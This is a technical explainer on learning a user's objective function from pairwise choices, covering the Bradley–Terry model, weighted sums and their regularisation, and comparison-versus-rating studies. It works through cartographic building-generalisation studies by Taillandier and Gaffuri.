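# Learning an objective function from a user's choices between two solutions, including ties and "both are bad" answers

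## What an objective function is, and why to learn it from comparisons

An objective function gives every possible solution to a problem a number, its score. An optimiser is a program that looks for the solution with the highest score. A solution can be anything a user can judge, such as a delivery route, a map drawing, a product configuration or an AI system's response. Each user also has their own valuation of a solution, the true score, which nobody can observe directly. An objective function is useful to the extent that it ranks solutions as the user would.

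Most users cannot write such a function down, but they can say which of two solutions to the same problem they prefer. A program can then search for a function that would have predicted their answers. Optimisation software for planning routes or configuring computers can get its objective function this way. AI developers use the same kind of data to train reward models, which are objective functions (usually neural networks) that guide the training of a language model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) also lists recommendation systems and psychology among the uses. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models using people's votes between two AI responses. This is easier in one respect than planning routes, because a leaderboard scores a fixed list of models, whereas a route planner needs a function that works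 on new routes.

### Measures, weights and the score

Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of a planner who wants to balance a route's duration, its fuel consumption and how familiar the driver is with it. Each of these is a measure, meaning one numerical property of a solution. The simplest and most common way to combine measures is a weighted sum:

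score(x) = w₁·m₁(x) + w₂·m₂(x) + … + wₙ·mₙ(x)

Here mᵢ(x) is the value of measure i for solution x, and the weight wᵢ is how much that measure counts. For example, a dispatcher might judge routes by punctuality, fuel saving and driver familiarity, each on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with true weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Measure | True weight | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
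| Fuel saving | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Driver familiarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| True score | | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Route A scores 3×0.8 + 2×0.3 + 1×0.5 = 3.5, and route B scores 3×0.5 + 2×0.6 + 1×0.4 = 3.1.

A weighted sum is an assumption about the dispatcher's preferences that could be wrong. A dispatcher might stop caring about fuel once a route runs late, and fixed weights cannot express that. The reason for accepting the assumption is largely practical. The number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a solver has to construct the best one without listing them all. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes that solvers often do not support non-linear functions.

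Suppose someone swaps the first two weights when setting up the software, so that punctuality gets 2 and fuel saving gets 3. Route A then scores 3.0 and route B scores 3.2. The optimiser returns B, which is the correct answer for the function it has, but the dispatcher loses 0.4 of true score. A better search algorithm would only find B sooner. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this error misweighting, which means that the function contains the right measures but gives them the wrong relative importance.

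### Why not ask for the weights?

Practitioners mostly find the weights of an objective function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight self-driving publications whose teams described how they arrived at their objective function. All eight teams wrote a linear function and then adjusted its weights or measures by hand until the system learned to drive acceptably.

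In a controlled study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*) asked eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the eight weights of an objective function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. The practitioners saw 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, along with the total score their current weights gave each clip. Five practitioners had only this information, and AI agents trained on their final weights hit the landing pad in 20% of attempts on average. The other six also saw a running measure of how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents did so in 63% of attempts.

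The groups were tiny. A mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 is what one would get if one practitioner in five succeeded completely and the other four failed. But both groups made many adjustments, about 50 per person without the extra figure and 44 with it. The expert judged 148 pairs of clips and set no weights. The experiment did not compare how long the judging and the tuning took, so it is much stronger evidence that setting weights is hard than that comparing clips is easy.

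### Comparing against scoring

Instead of giving weights, the user can also score each solution directly, say from 1 to 5. Researchers have many times tested scoring against comparing two solutions, with mixed results.

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, asked six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages to assess the results of 51 search queries. For each query, they combined the top five pages from three search engines, which gave an average of 11.9 different pages. In one interface, the assessors graded each page separately on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect. In another, they saw two pages side by side and picked the more relevant one. They had no button for "equal", but they could mark a page as Bad, which removed it from all later pairs.

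When one assessor preferred a page, a second assessor preferred the same page 75 to 77% of the time. When Carterette and colleagues instead derived preferences from the grades, choosing at random between pages with the same grade, agreement was only 66 or 67%. If assessors would agree on more than about 80% of those tied pairs, grades would give higher agreement than direct preferences. That seems unlikely, since assessors agreed on only about 76% of pairs overall and pages with equal grades are presumably harder to tell apart.

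A comparison took a median of 2.87 seconds and a grade took 6.33. Some of that gap arose because the winning page stayed on screen for the next pair, so the assessor already knew it, but even with a page the assessor had not seen before, a comparison took only 3.89 seconds. Assessors who preferred one page to a second and the second to a third also preferred the first to the third in over 99% of cases. Without that consistency, a single score per solution could not represent their preferences. They were much less reliable at expressing how strongly they felt. When the interface also offered a "definitely" button and one assessor used it, a second assessor did the same only 13 to 25% of the time.

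Direct comparisons can be more accurate than comparisons made by sorting people's scores, even though scores might seem to contain at least as much information. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods in seven online tasks with 100 people per task, each of whom either gave numbers or compared pairs. If people compared by first scoring both items in their heads, sorted scores would be as accurate as direct comparisons, but they were less accurate in all seven tasks. The error was 18% for sorted scores against 6% for comparisons when people judged the areas of circles, and 46% against 17% when they judged distances between cities. Comparing was also faster (31 seconds against 70 for guessing ages from photographs). There was hardly any difference in error (31% against 29%) for judging advertising taglines, the task nearest to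 a matter of taste, where "error" means that people disagreed with one another.

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a number from 0 to 100 can give several. Shah and colleagues proved that under standard models the squared error shrinks at the same rate for both formats as answers accumulate, so the better format depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They advise trying both first on a few items with known answers, but there are no known answers for a user's taste.

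In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each type of painting. The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers.

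In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal documents of three intended quality levels, either by comparing two documents or by scoring one against an expert's checklist, called a rubric. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. These correlations pool many judgements, so they exaggerate how much the two methods differ on a single judgement. One comparison favoured the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric took 4.73 minutes to complete.

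However, the better documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in 300 further comparisons and estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. This does not prove a bias, since thorough legal work may need more words, but a function learned from such answers could still end up rewarding length for its own sake.

The strongest evidence against preferring comparisons to marks comes from school examinations. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher took 150 English essays that 16 judges had compared in pairs and 17 other examiners had marked. They replaced each judge's choice between two essays with the one a marker had given the higher mark, then applied the same statistics. The resulting scores predicted the pupils' other English results about as well as the real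 comparisons did, so putting essays side by side did not itself improve the predictions. The benefit came from having about 13 judgements per essay and from statistics that cancel out the difference between harsh and lenient markers. The real comparisons took roughly as long as marking every essay three times, but predicted only as well as marking each one twice.

With a panel of judges, comparisons avoid the problem that some judges rate more harshly than others. That benefit doesn't apply when learning the objective function of a single user, although one person's use of a rating scale can still drift over an afternoon.

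Comparing can be slower than rating. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people spent half an hour rating and half an hour comparing one- to two-second clips of simulated moving figures. They made 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison required watching two clips, and the rating scale had only two levels, so raters didn't have to make the finer distinctions a longer scale requires. With eight participants, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time, though raters agreed more when they compared. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), another small test, comparing was much faster, but agreement rose for some raters and fell for others.

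Consistency is therefore a stronger reason than speed to use comparisons. Comparing two solutions is faster than using a five-point scale or a long rubric, but slower than pressing a thumbs-up button.

Ratings and choices may not measure the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for the same AI responses, and in 58% of 500 comparisons the choice did not match the ratings. "Equal" counted as a separate answer, so some mismatches will be a tie in one format and a preference in the other. But the annotators also seemed to favor dense responses when rating and accurate ones when choosing, and more data would not remove that difference.

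### From a gap in scores to a choice

Users do not always pick the solution with the higher true score. They misread things, hesitate, or weigh matters a little differently on another day. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by making the choice a matter of chance. If s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, then

P(user picks A) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

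For the two routes, the gap is 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4. Since e^−0.4 is about 0.67, the chance of choosing A is 1/1.67, or about 60%. It would be 50% with no gap, about 73% with a gap of 1, and about 95% with a gap of 3. A dispatcher who picks route B may still have the weights assumed here, because that choice has a probability of about 40% under the model. Learning works in the other direction, starting with many answers and finding the weights that make them most probable.

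The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score gives the routes 13.5 and 13.1, but the gap is still 0.4 and A still wins about 60% of the time. As Pukdee and colleagues note, comparisons determine the score function only up to a constant shift.

The weighted sum has the same problem, even though it gives route A exactly 3.5. It has no constant only by convention. A formula with an extra 10 at the end would predict every choice equally well, so the answers give no reason to prefer either one.

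Plain choices, the answers that name one solution as better, can rank solutions but cannot show whether any of them is good enough. Suppose two dispatchers share the weights 3, 2 and 1. The first accepts any route that scores at least 3 and would send a driver down either A or B. The second requires at least 4 and would rather hire a courier than use either route. Both would choose A over B about 60% of the time, and we could not tell them apart even after asking about a thousand more pairs. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) makes the same point about averages: comparisons, unlike ratings, contain no information about the average quality of a set of items.

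Whether this is a defect depends on what the function is for. If a van has to leave at eight, the dispatcher needs the best available route and the constant is irrelevant. The constant matters when doing nothing, or asking for new solutions, is also an option. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by adding ratings, using the paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed most to map the ranking onto the 1–5 scale.

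The alternative is to let the user choose among four answers during the comparison: A is better, B is better, neither is better than the other (a tie), or both are bad. The Bradley–Terry formula covers only the first two. A tie is still a relative judgment, and usually means that the gap between the two solutions is small. "Both are bad" places each solution below the user's acceptability threshold, the score below which a solution is not worth having, so it can supply the zero point that the first two answers leave open. Carterette's assessors had a similar option, a Bad button, but they agreed on it less than on anything else in that interface. When one assessor rejected both pages of a pair, a second did so only 57% of the time.

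## A complete case from map-making

Two small studies by Patrick Taillandier and Julien Gaffuri cover the whole procedure, from the questions a user answers to a finished objective function. Both are about drawing buildings on maps. At a scale of 1:25,000, a house ten metres wide is 0.4 millimetres across on paper, so a cartographer enlarges it, removes small recesses in its walls and squares its corners. Cartographers call this generalisation.

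A map-making program can produce many simplified versions of the same building, and it needs an objective function to choose among them. In *Objective Function Designing Led by User Preferences Acquisition*, Taillandier and Gaffuri (2012) worked with AGENT, a system that several mapping agencies used for map production. AGENT tries sequences of operations on each building, scores every version it reaches and looks for the best. The score was usually a weighted mean of several measures, often with whole-number weights from 1 to 10. Taillandier and Gaffuri name three problems with the weighted mean: its scores are too much alike, it cannot represent a sudden change in quality, and its weights become hard to set once there are more than five measures.

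Map-making researchers had already tried learning from samples. *Generalisation, symbol specification and map evaluation* (2011) describes CARTABLE, a 2003 prototype that showed users four simplified versions of an object, asked which ones they liked, and then worked out settings for the simplifying operations. Taillandier and Gaffuri instead wanted a function that could score any version, whichever operations had produced it.

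The drawing itself is still hard to automate. *Towards Graph-Based Deep Learning for Map Generalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks on building maps of Stuttgart at different scales, but the networks still had trouble predicting exactly where each corner should move. Such networks also learn the standard that the existing maps follow, which may not be the one a particular user wants.

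### Fifty comparisons by one expert

In the first study, the screen showed the original building at the top and two simplified versions below it. A single expert in generalisation could pick either version or answer that the two were equally good or equally bad. The expert answered 50 comparisons for fitting the function and another 50, on buildings from a different area, for testing it.

The function used six measures, each running from 0 (requirement not met at all) to 100 (fully met). Three of them are size (whether the building is big enough to read), granularity (whether it is free of tiny details) and squareness (whether corners that were nearly square have become square). The other three measure how well the new outline preserves the original's convexity (roughly, how few dents it has), elongation and orientation.

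Taillandier and Gaffuri propose four kinds of question in a fixed order. The expert first compares pairs in which both versions have the same values on every measure, so any function of those measures must give them the same score. If the expert still prefers one, the measures leave out something that matters, and no choice of weights can fix that, so it helps to check for this before working on the weights.

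The expert next compares pairs that differ in only one measure, which shows how quality changes with that measure. The expert might call squareness values of 90 and 100 equally good but prefer 50 to 40. These answers barely constrain the size of a weight, because any positive weight predicts that the higher value wins.

We learn more about the weights from pairs that differ in two measures. Suppose version A is 10 points better on squareness and version B is 20 points better on size. If the expert picks A, 10 times the squareness weight must exceed 20 times the size weight, so the squareness weight is more than twice the size weight. A few more answers with different trade-offs can narrow the range of possible ratios from both ends.

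Random pairs come last. They can differ in many measures at once, as the versions AGENT has to choose between often do.

This order does not depend on the expert's earlier answers. Taillandier and Gaffuri suggest that future strategies could use them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot uses earlier answers to ask about pairs that differ in the features it is uncertain about.

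### From answers to weights and rules

The program then looks for an objective function f that agrees with the answers. An answer about versions A and B is compatible with f in three cases:

- the expert preferred A, and f(A) > f(B)
- the expert preferred B, and f(B) > f(A)
- the expert called them equal, and f(A) = f(B)

Anything else is incompatible. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some chance in the expert's choices, but this test does not. Each comparison then gets an error:

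error = 0 if the answer is compatible

error = 40 + |f(A) − f(B)| if it is incompatible

The global error is the mean over all comparisons. Since scores run from 0 to 100, it can lie anywhere between 0 and 140.

The fixed penalty adds 40 points to the error for every incompatible answer, however small the gap in scores. Without it, a function could keep its error near zero by giving all versions almost the same score, however it ranked them. With an enormous penalty, the search would do little more than minimise the number of incompatible answers. At 40, the search accepts one more incompatible answer only if this reduces the sum of the gaps by more than 40 points. Taillandier and Gaffuri chose 40 as a compromise and report no results for other values.

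Even if every weight is a whole number from 0 to 9, six weights allow a million combinations. The error also changes in jumps, because a small change in a weight can reverse the order of a pair, so the search can't follow a gradient. Taillandier and Gaffuri used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate weight sets, favours those with the lowest error, and combines and randomly alters them over many generations. It can find good weights without trying every combination, but it doesn't guarantee the best ones.

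One set of weights may not fit all the answers, because a cartographer's priorities might change with the situation, like those of the dispatcher who stops caring about fuel once a route runs late. If incompatible answers remain, the program labels each version by whether it came from a compatible or an incompatible comparison. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, then looks for conditions on the measures that separate the two groups, such as "convexity below 83". These conditions divide the versions into regions, each with its own weights, and the genetic algorithm searches for all the weights together. The program keeps the split only if the error falls, and it stops splitting when every answer fits or the error no longer improves.

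### What the program learned

The program ended up with three regions. For versions with convexity below 83, the learned rule was

score = (6×convexity + 2×elongation + 9×squareness + 2×granularity + 2×orientation + 7×size) / 28

The weights add up to 28, so dividing by 28 keeps the score between 0 and 100. The other two rules have the same form with different weights.

| Measure | Convexity below 83 | Convexity from 83 to below 93 | Convexity above 93 |
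|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Elongation | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Squareness | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Granularity | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Orientation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Size | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum of weights | 28 | 28 | 30 |

The printed rules leave out a convexity of exactly 93, which is presumably a slip.

Taillandier and Gaffuri chose this form so that experts in the field could read the function and check it, and checking it reveals a problem. A version with convexity 82, elongation 90, squareness 100, granularity 70, orientation 100 and size 80 scores 88.3. If convexity alone rises to 83, the second set of weights applies and the score drops to 81.5. The new outline is slightly more faithful to the original but loses almost 7 points, so an optimiser would avoid it. The expert is unlikely to have wanted this. Taillandier and Gaffuri wanted a function that could represent sudden changes in quality, but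 their method doesn't prevent the score from changing in the wrong direction where two regions meet.

The weights also change a lot. Squareness goes from 9 to 1 to 3, and granularity from 2 to 7 and back to 2. The program had to estimate 18 weights and two thresholds from 50 answers, so a few answers may have caused some of these changes.

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that finds regions directly from the choices, without first fitting weights and looking for where they fail. For each possible threshold on a measure, the program counts the comparisons with the winner above the threshold and the loser below it. It subtracts the number of comparisons that go the other way, takes the absolute value and divides by the total number of comparisons.

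Suppose three solutions have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on some measure, and the user prefers the middle one to both others and the lowest to the highest. A threshold of 0.6 separates two of the three pairs, and the preferred solution is below it in both, so it scores 2/3. A threshold of 0.3 also separates two pairs, but the preferred solution is above it in one and below it in the other, so they cancel out and it scores 0. The program therefore splits at 0.6 first.

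Each region gets one value instead of a set of weights, so the model cannot rank two solutions in the same region. Quadt and colleagues found that their method was better than two rivals at finding the most preferred solution, although its final set of solutions was slightly worse on average. Their benchmark tests used formulas in place of users, whereas Taillandier and Gaffuri used one real expert.

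### Five incompatible answers in each set

The learned function was incompatible with 5 of the 50 answers used for fitting and 5 of the 50 test answers. The global error was 4.25 on the fitting answers and 4.63 on the test answers. Because the penalty is known, we can work out how far apart the scores were in the incompatible pairs.

| | Fitting set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of errors (50 × global error) | 212.5 | 231.5 |
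| Fixed penalties (5 × 40) | 200 | 200 |
| Sum of gaps | 12.5 | 31.5 |
| Average gap per incompatible pair | 2.5 | 6.3 |

These gaps are small on a scale of 100, but not all of them are near misses. Taillandier and Gaffuri attribute several of the incompatible answers to missing measures, because they found versions with identical measures that differed in quality. Such a pair always has a gap of 0, which lowers the average. If two of the five incompatible test pairs were of this kind, the average gap for the other three would be 10.5 points.

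The function did about as well on new buildings as on the ones used to fit it, but fifty comparisons leave a wide margin of error around a rate of 10%. The same expert supplied both sets of answers, so the result may not hold for other cartographers. Taillandier and Gaffuri did not report how a single set of weights, or weights set by hand, would have done on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much the splitting helped.

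I would trust the function least on ties.

A tie counts as satisfied only if the two scores are exactly equal. Under the first rule, one extra point of squareness raises the score by 9/28, or 0.32. Hardly anyone could see such a difference, and an expert who calls the two versions equal is surely right, yet the error is 40.32. That is more than half the error for scores 30 points apart, which is 70.

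Only five answers in the fitting set were incompatible, so at most five can have been ties between versions with unequal scores. Either the expert rarely called two versions equal, or most of the pairs the expert called equal got identical scores. Giving a measure no weight is one way to get identical scores, and orientation has a weight of 0 in two of the three regions. Ties may have caused those zeros, but this is a guess because the paper does not give the number of ties.

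The program also stores "equally good" and "equally bad" as the same answer. This hides whether either version is acceptable, and it can add false information. Suppose one version is too small to read and the other has turned by 30 degrees. The expert calls them equally bad, meaning only that neither is usable, but the program looks for weights that penalize the two faults equally.

### Graded answers and a tolerance band

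Taillandier and Gaffuri (2012), in *Designing generalisation evaluation function through human-machine dialogue*, changed the possible answers, the formula and the search. The user could now call either version slightly better, better or far better than the other, or call the two equivalent, for seven options in all.

Each answer corresponds to a range of score gaps. "Equivalent" allows any gap up to a set maximum, so the scores no longer have to match exactly. "Slightly better" and "better" each have a minimum and a maximum gap, and "far better" has only a minimum. The paper does not give these limits. If the limit for equivalence were 3 points, the tie with a gap of 0.32 would incur no penalty.

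*Generalisation, symbol specification and map evaluation*, an earlier work on maps, offers some guidance on how wide such a band should be. It describes two thresholds for judging a property such as a building's orientation. Below the first, nobody can see the difference between two values. Below the second, people can see that a value differs from the intended one but still accept it. Someone would have to convert these thresholds into points of overall score, and the two could give bands of quite different widths.

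The grades also make the test stricter. If the user calls A slightly better and the function scores it 40 points higher, the order is right but the answer may still be incompatible. The test therefore relies heavily on the user's sense of how much better one version is, and Carterette's web-page assessors agreed poorly on that.

The new formula adds a power p, a whole number of at least 1, to the weighted mean:

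score = [ Σ(wᵢ·mᵢ)^p / Σwᵢ^p ]^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted mean. Higher values of p give more influence to the measures on which a building does well. For two equally weighted measures with values of 100 and 40, the score is 70 when p = 1, 76 when p = 2 and 93 when p = 10. No permitted value of p gives more influence to the measures on which a building does badly, so the formula is a poor fit for a user who finds a building unacceptable if it has one serious fault.

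The search started from a function that an AGENT expert had written. Taillandier and Gaffuri assumed that experts can usually write a good general-purpose function, which then needs adapting to a particular user. They used tabu search, which changes one parameter at a time (a weight or p) and avoids returning to recently tried settings. The error was now the percentage of incompatible answers.

| | Expert's initial function | Learned function |
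|---|---|---|
| Fitting set | 44.1% | 27.4% |
| Test set | 40.1% | 29.0% |

On the test set, learning reduced the error by 11.1 percentage points, to 29%. This is not comparable with the 10% error in the first study, because an answer in the second study had to match in strength as well as direction.

Each set had 100 comparisons, and the paper does not state how many people answered them. The percentages have decimals, although 100 answers that are each either compatible or incompatible should give a whole number. Averaging several runs of the search could explain the decimals for the learned function but not for the initial one, which stays the same in every run. Averaging over several users would explain both, but the paper does not mention this.

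### How the errors revealed a missing measure

The five measures used in the second study did not include orientation. When two versions differed only in orientation, the user always preferred the one whose orientation was closer to the original building's. The function gave both versions the same score, so no choice of weights could make it match these answers.

Taillandier and Gaffuri found the gap by examining the incompatible comparisons. The most useful are those in which the user clearly prefers one solution but the measures are the same for both. One such answer could be a mistake, but a consistent preference needs an explanation. A program can list these pairs, but a person still has to look at the drawings and notice that one building has been rotated.

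They give the missing measure as one reason the error did not fall further, but do not report how many incompatible answers it accounts for or whether refitting with it would have helped. The first study included orientation, and its expert still distinguished between versions with identical measures, so something else must have been missing there.

Professionals leave requirements out of written specifications too. *Generalisation, symbol specification and map evaluation* describes a European test of commercial software in which participants had to produce maps that met a written list of constraints. Participants also tried to satisfy some constraints that were not on the list, and the people who wrote the list later approved of this. Most of the unlisted constraints concerned the positions of objects relative to one another and their distribution across the map. Comparing two drawings of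 a single building would never reveal such requirements, because they depend on what surrounds the building. Taillandier and Gaffuri planned to extend their questions to groups of objects and eventually to complete maps.

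## Fitting a function to plain choices

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the user's answers changes smoothly with the weights. A program can therefore follow the gradient to the weights that make those answers most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. The map-making program had no gradient to follow.

### The likelihood and its gradient

For one comparison, let Δ be the measures of the chosen solution minus those of the rejected one. If the dispatcher picks route A over route B, Δ is (0.3, −0.3, 0.1), because A is 0.3 better on punctuality, 0.3 worse on fuel saving and 0.1 better on driver familiarity. The gap in score is the weighted sum of these differences:

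w·Δ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

The Bradley–Terry probability of the answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−w·Δ)). If the answers are independent of one another given the weights, the probability of all of them together is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum over the comparisons k:

log-likelihood = −Σₖ log(1 + e^(−w·Δₖ))

Its derivative with respect to the weight wᵢ is

Σₖ Δₖᵢ · 1 / (1 + e^(w·Δₖ))

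The fraction is the probability that the model gave to the answer the user did not choose. It is close to 0 if the model confidently predicted the choice and close to 1 if it confidently predicted the opposite. Each answer therefore moves the weights towards the strengths of the chosen solution, and moves them further when the model gave that choice a low probability.

When the objective is a weighted sum, the log-likelihood has no false peaks where a program climbing uphill could get stuck. At the true peak, the slope is zero with respect to every weight, so the average punctuality of the chosen routes exactly matches the model's prediction, as does the average of every other measure.

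### Three update rules

A program can also adjust the weights after each answer. Defresne and colleagues write three such rules as one formula:

new weights = old weights + η·α·Δ

Here η is the step size, and only the multiplier α differs between the rules. Suppose the weights start at (1, 1, 1) and η = 1. Route A scores 1.6 and route B scores 1.5, so under the model the user has a 52.5% chance of choosing A.

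| Rule | Multiplier α | If the user picks A | If the user picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | Always 1 | (1.3, 0.7, 1.1) | (0.7, 1.3, 0.9) |
| Structured perceptron | 1 after a wrong prediction, otherwise 0 | (1, 1, 1) | (0.7, 1.3, 0.9) |
| Maximum likelihood | Probability the model gave to the other answer | (1.14, 0.86, 1.05) | (0.84, 1.16, 0.95) |

With maximum likelihood, α is 0.475 when the user picks A, so the weight on punctuality rises by 0.475 × 0.3, or about 0.14. The answer counts as weak evidence because the model gave the two solutions nearly equal probabilities.

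The rules also behave differently once the weights are correct. With the true weights of 3, 2 and 1, the dispatcher picks A 60% of the time. Maximum likelihood then moves the weights by 0.4 of the difference A − B when the dispatcher picks A, and by 0.6 of it in the opposite direction when the dispatcher picks B, so the average step is zero. The preference perceptron moves them by 0.2 of the difference on average, and they keep growing. The structured perceptron moves them only when the dispatcher picks B, so all its steps lead away from the correct weights.

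The preference perceptron makes more sense in its original setting. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) had the system show the best solution under its current weights and the user reply with a somewhat better one, so every reply was a correction. They proved that the average regret (the true score lost per round) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds if each reply closes some fixed fraction of the distance to the best solution. The proof assumes that the current weights never already favour the user's solution. This assumption fails when a program shows two solutions and the user confirms the predicted winner.

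After each new answer, Defresne and colleagues also refitted the weights to all the answers so far, so early answers counted as much as recent ones. Refitting is fast because there are so few weights, so I would do it by default for a single user.

### Why consistent answers need regularisation

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives an example in which player A beats player B five times in a row. If A wins each game with probability p, the probability of five wins is p⁵, which is highest when p is 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, p can be 1 only if the gap between the players' scores is infinite, but five games are hardly enough to rule out a win for B.

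A weighted sum has the same problem whenever some set of weights ranks every chosen solution above the rejected one. Such data are called separable. Doubling those weights doubles every gap in score and makes every answer more probable, so no finite weights fit best. After a single choice of route A, weights of (3, 2, 1) give that choice a probability of 60%, (30, 20, 10) give it 98%, and (300, 200, 100) give it practically 100%.

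Separable data are normal at the start of a session. With three measures, the first three answers are nearly always separable if the weights can be negative. If the user is perfectly consistent and their taste is a weighted sum of the measures, the data stay separable however many answers the program collects.

The ranking can still be good. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the ratios between the weights converge, though very slowly, even as the weights grow without limit. Those ratios are enough to find the best route, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves it unchanged. But the predicted probabilities drift towards 0 and 1, and the size of a gap no longer indicates how reliably the user would choose the better solution.

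The usual remedy, called ridge regularisation, is to subtract a penalty, λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²), from the log-likelihood. This keeps the weights finite, and a larger λ pulls them closer to zero. The measures should be on similar scales, as the dispatcher's are, or the penalty will restrict some weights far more than others.

For a fixed list of items, such as the AI models on a leaderboard, Glickman proposes adding invented results to the data. Each item in a pair gets δ extra wins over the other, where δ can be a fraction. The analyst chooses δ by deciding how likely A should be to beat B again after beating it once. If that probability is 75%, δ is 0.5, and five straight wins then imply a 92% chance of winning the next comparison.

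Glickman's other method gives every item a small invented win and loss against a phantom player with a score of 0. This also fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every score without changing the fit to the real comparisons. The constant is only a convention, because no one compared any item with the phantom.

One can choose the strength of any of these penalties by checking which value best predicts answers left out of the fitting. Glickman warns that very small or highly separated data sets may not contain enough information for this. A single user's answers would often form such a data set.

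### Keeping a distribution over weights

Maximum likelihood returns one set of weights even when others fit almost as well. Bayesian fitting instead assigns a probability to every possible set. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each set before the user has given any answers, and multiplies it by the probability of the user's answers under those weights. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

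Suppose only two sets of weights are possible for the dispatcher, (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1), and each starts with a probability of 50%. The dispatcher has a 60% chance of picking route A under the first set and a 45% chance under the second. If the dispatcher picks A, the probability of the first set rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.45), or 57%. After ten such answers, each about a different pair of routes but with the same 60% and 45% chances, it would reach about 95%.

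A method that assumes error-free answers would discard (2, 3, 1) after the first answer. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) makes this assumption and uses each answer to rule out some of the possible functions. This is efficient with a careful user, but one wrong answer can permanently remove the right weights. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses a Bradley–Terry likelihood, which leaves some probability on functions that contradict some of the answers.

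Ridge regularisation is a simplified form of Bayesian fitting. Glickman notes that it finds the peak of the posterior when each weight has a normal prior centred on zero. The prior's variance is 1/(2λ). If an expert has already written a reasonable function, as in the second map-making study, the prior can be centred on the expert's weights instead.

The exact posterior usually has no simple formula, and Defresne and colleagues consider Bayesian methods computationally demanding to train. They instead fit 25 sets of weights from different random starting points and treat disagreement among the sets as a sign of uncertainty.

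### Weighted sum, Gaussian process or neural network

A weighted sum needs the least data of the three, and a person can read it. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) allows each term to be a function of the original measures, so the sum can also represent interactions between them. For the dispatcher who stops caring about fuel once a route runs late, one could add a measure equal to punctuality times fuel saving. The likelihood and gradient stay the same, but the solver must be able to handle the new term.

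Adding every possible interaction soon requires a large number of examples. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) studies functions that assign values to bundles of n items. If up to k items can interact, the number of examples its method needs grows roughly as nᵏ. For 20 items, that is 400 for interactions between two items and 8,000 for three, before constant factors. For the much broader class of functions with diminishing returns, the guarantee covers only pairs in which one bundle is worth about √n times the other, or 10 times for 100 items. These are worst-case results, and a real user may be easier to learn from.

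A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and it assumes no formula for the score. Under this distribution, solutions with similar measures tend to have similar scores, so an answer about one route also changes the estimates for similar routes. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) recommends Gaussian processes when data are scarce. But if there are many measures, few solutions are close to one another, so each answer provides less information about the rest.

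The posterior again has no exact formula, so *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the most probable function. The learned function has no weights for a user to inspect, and a route-planning solver cannot easily maximise it. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree that people can read.

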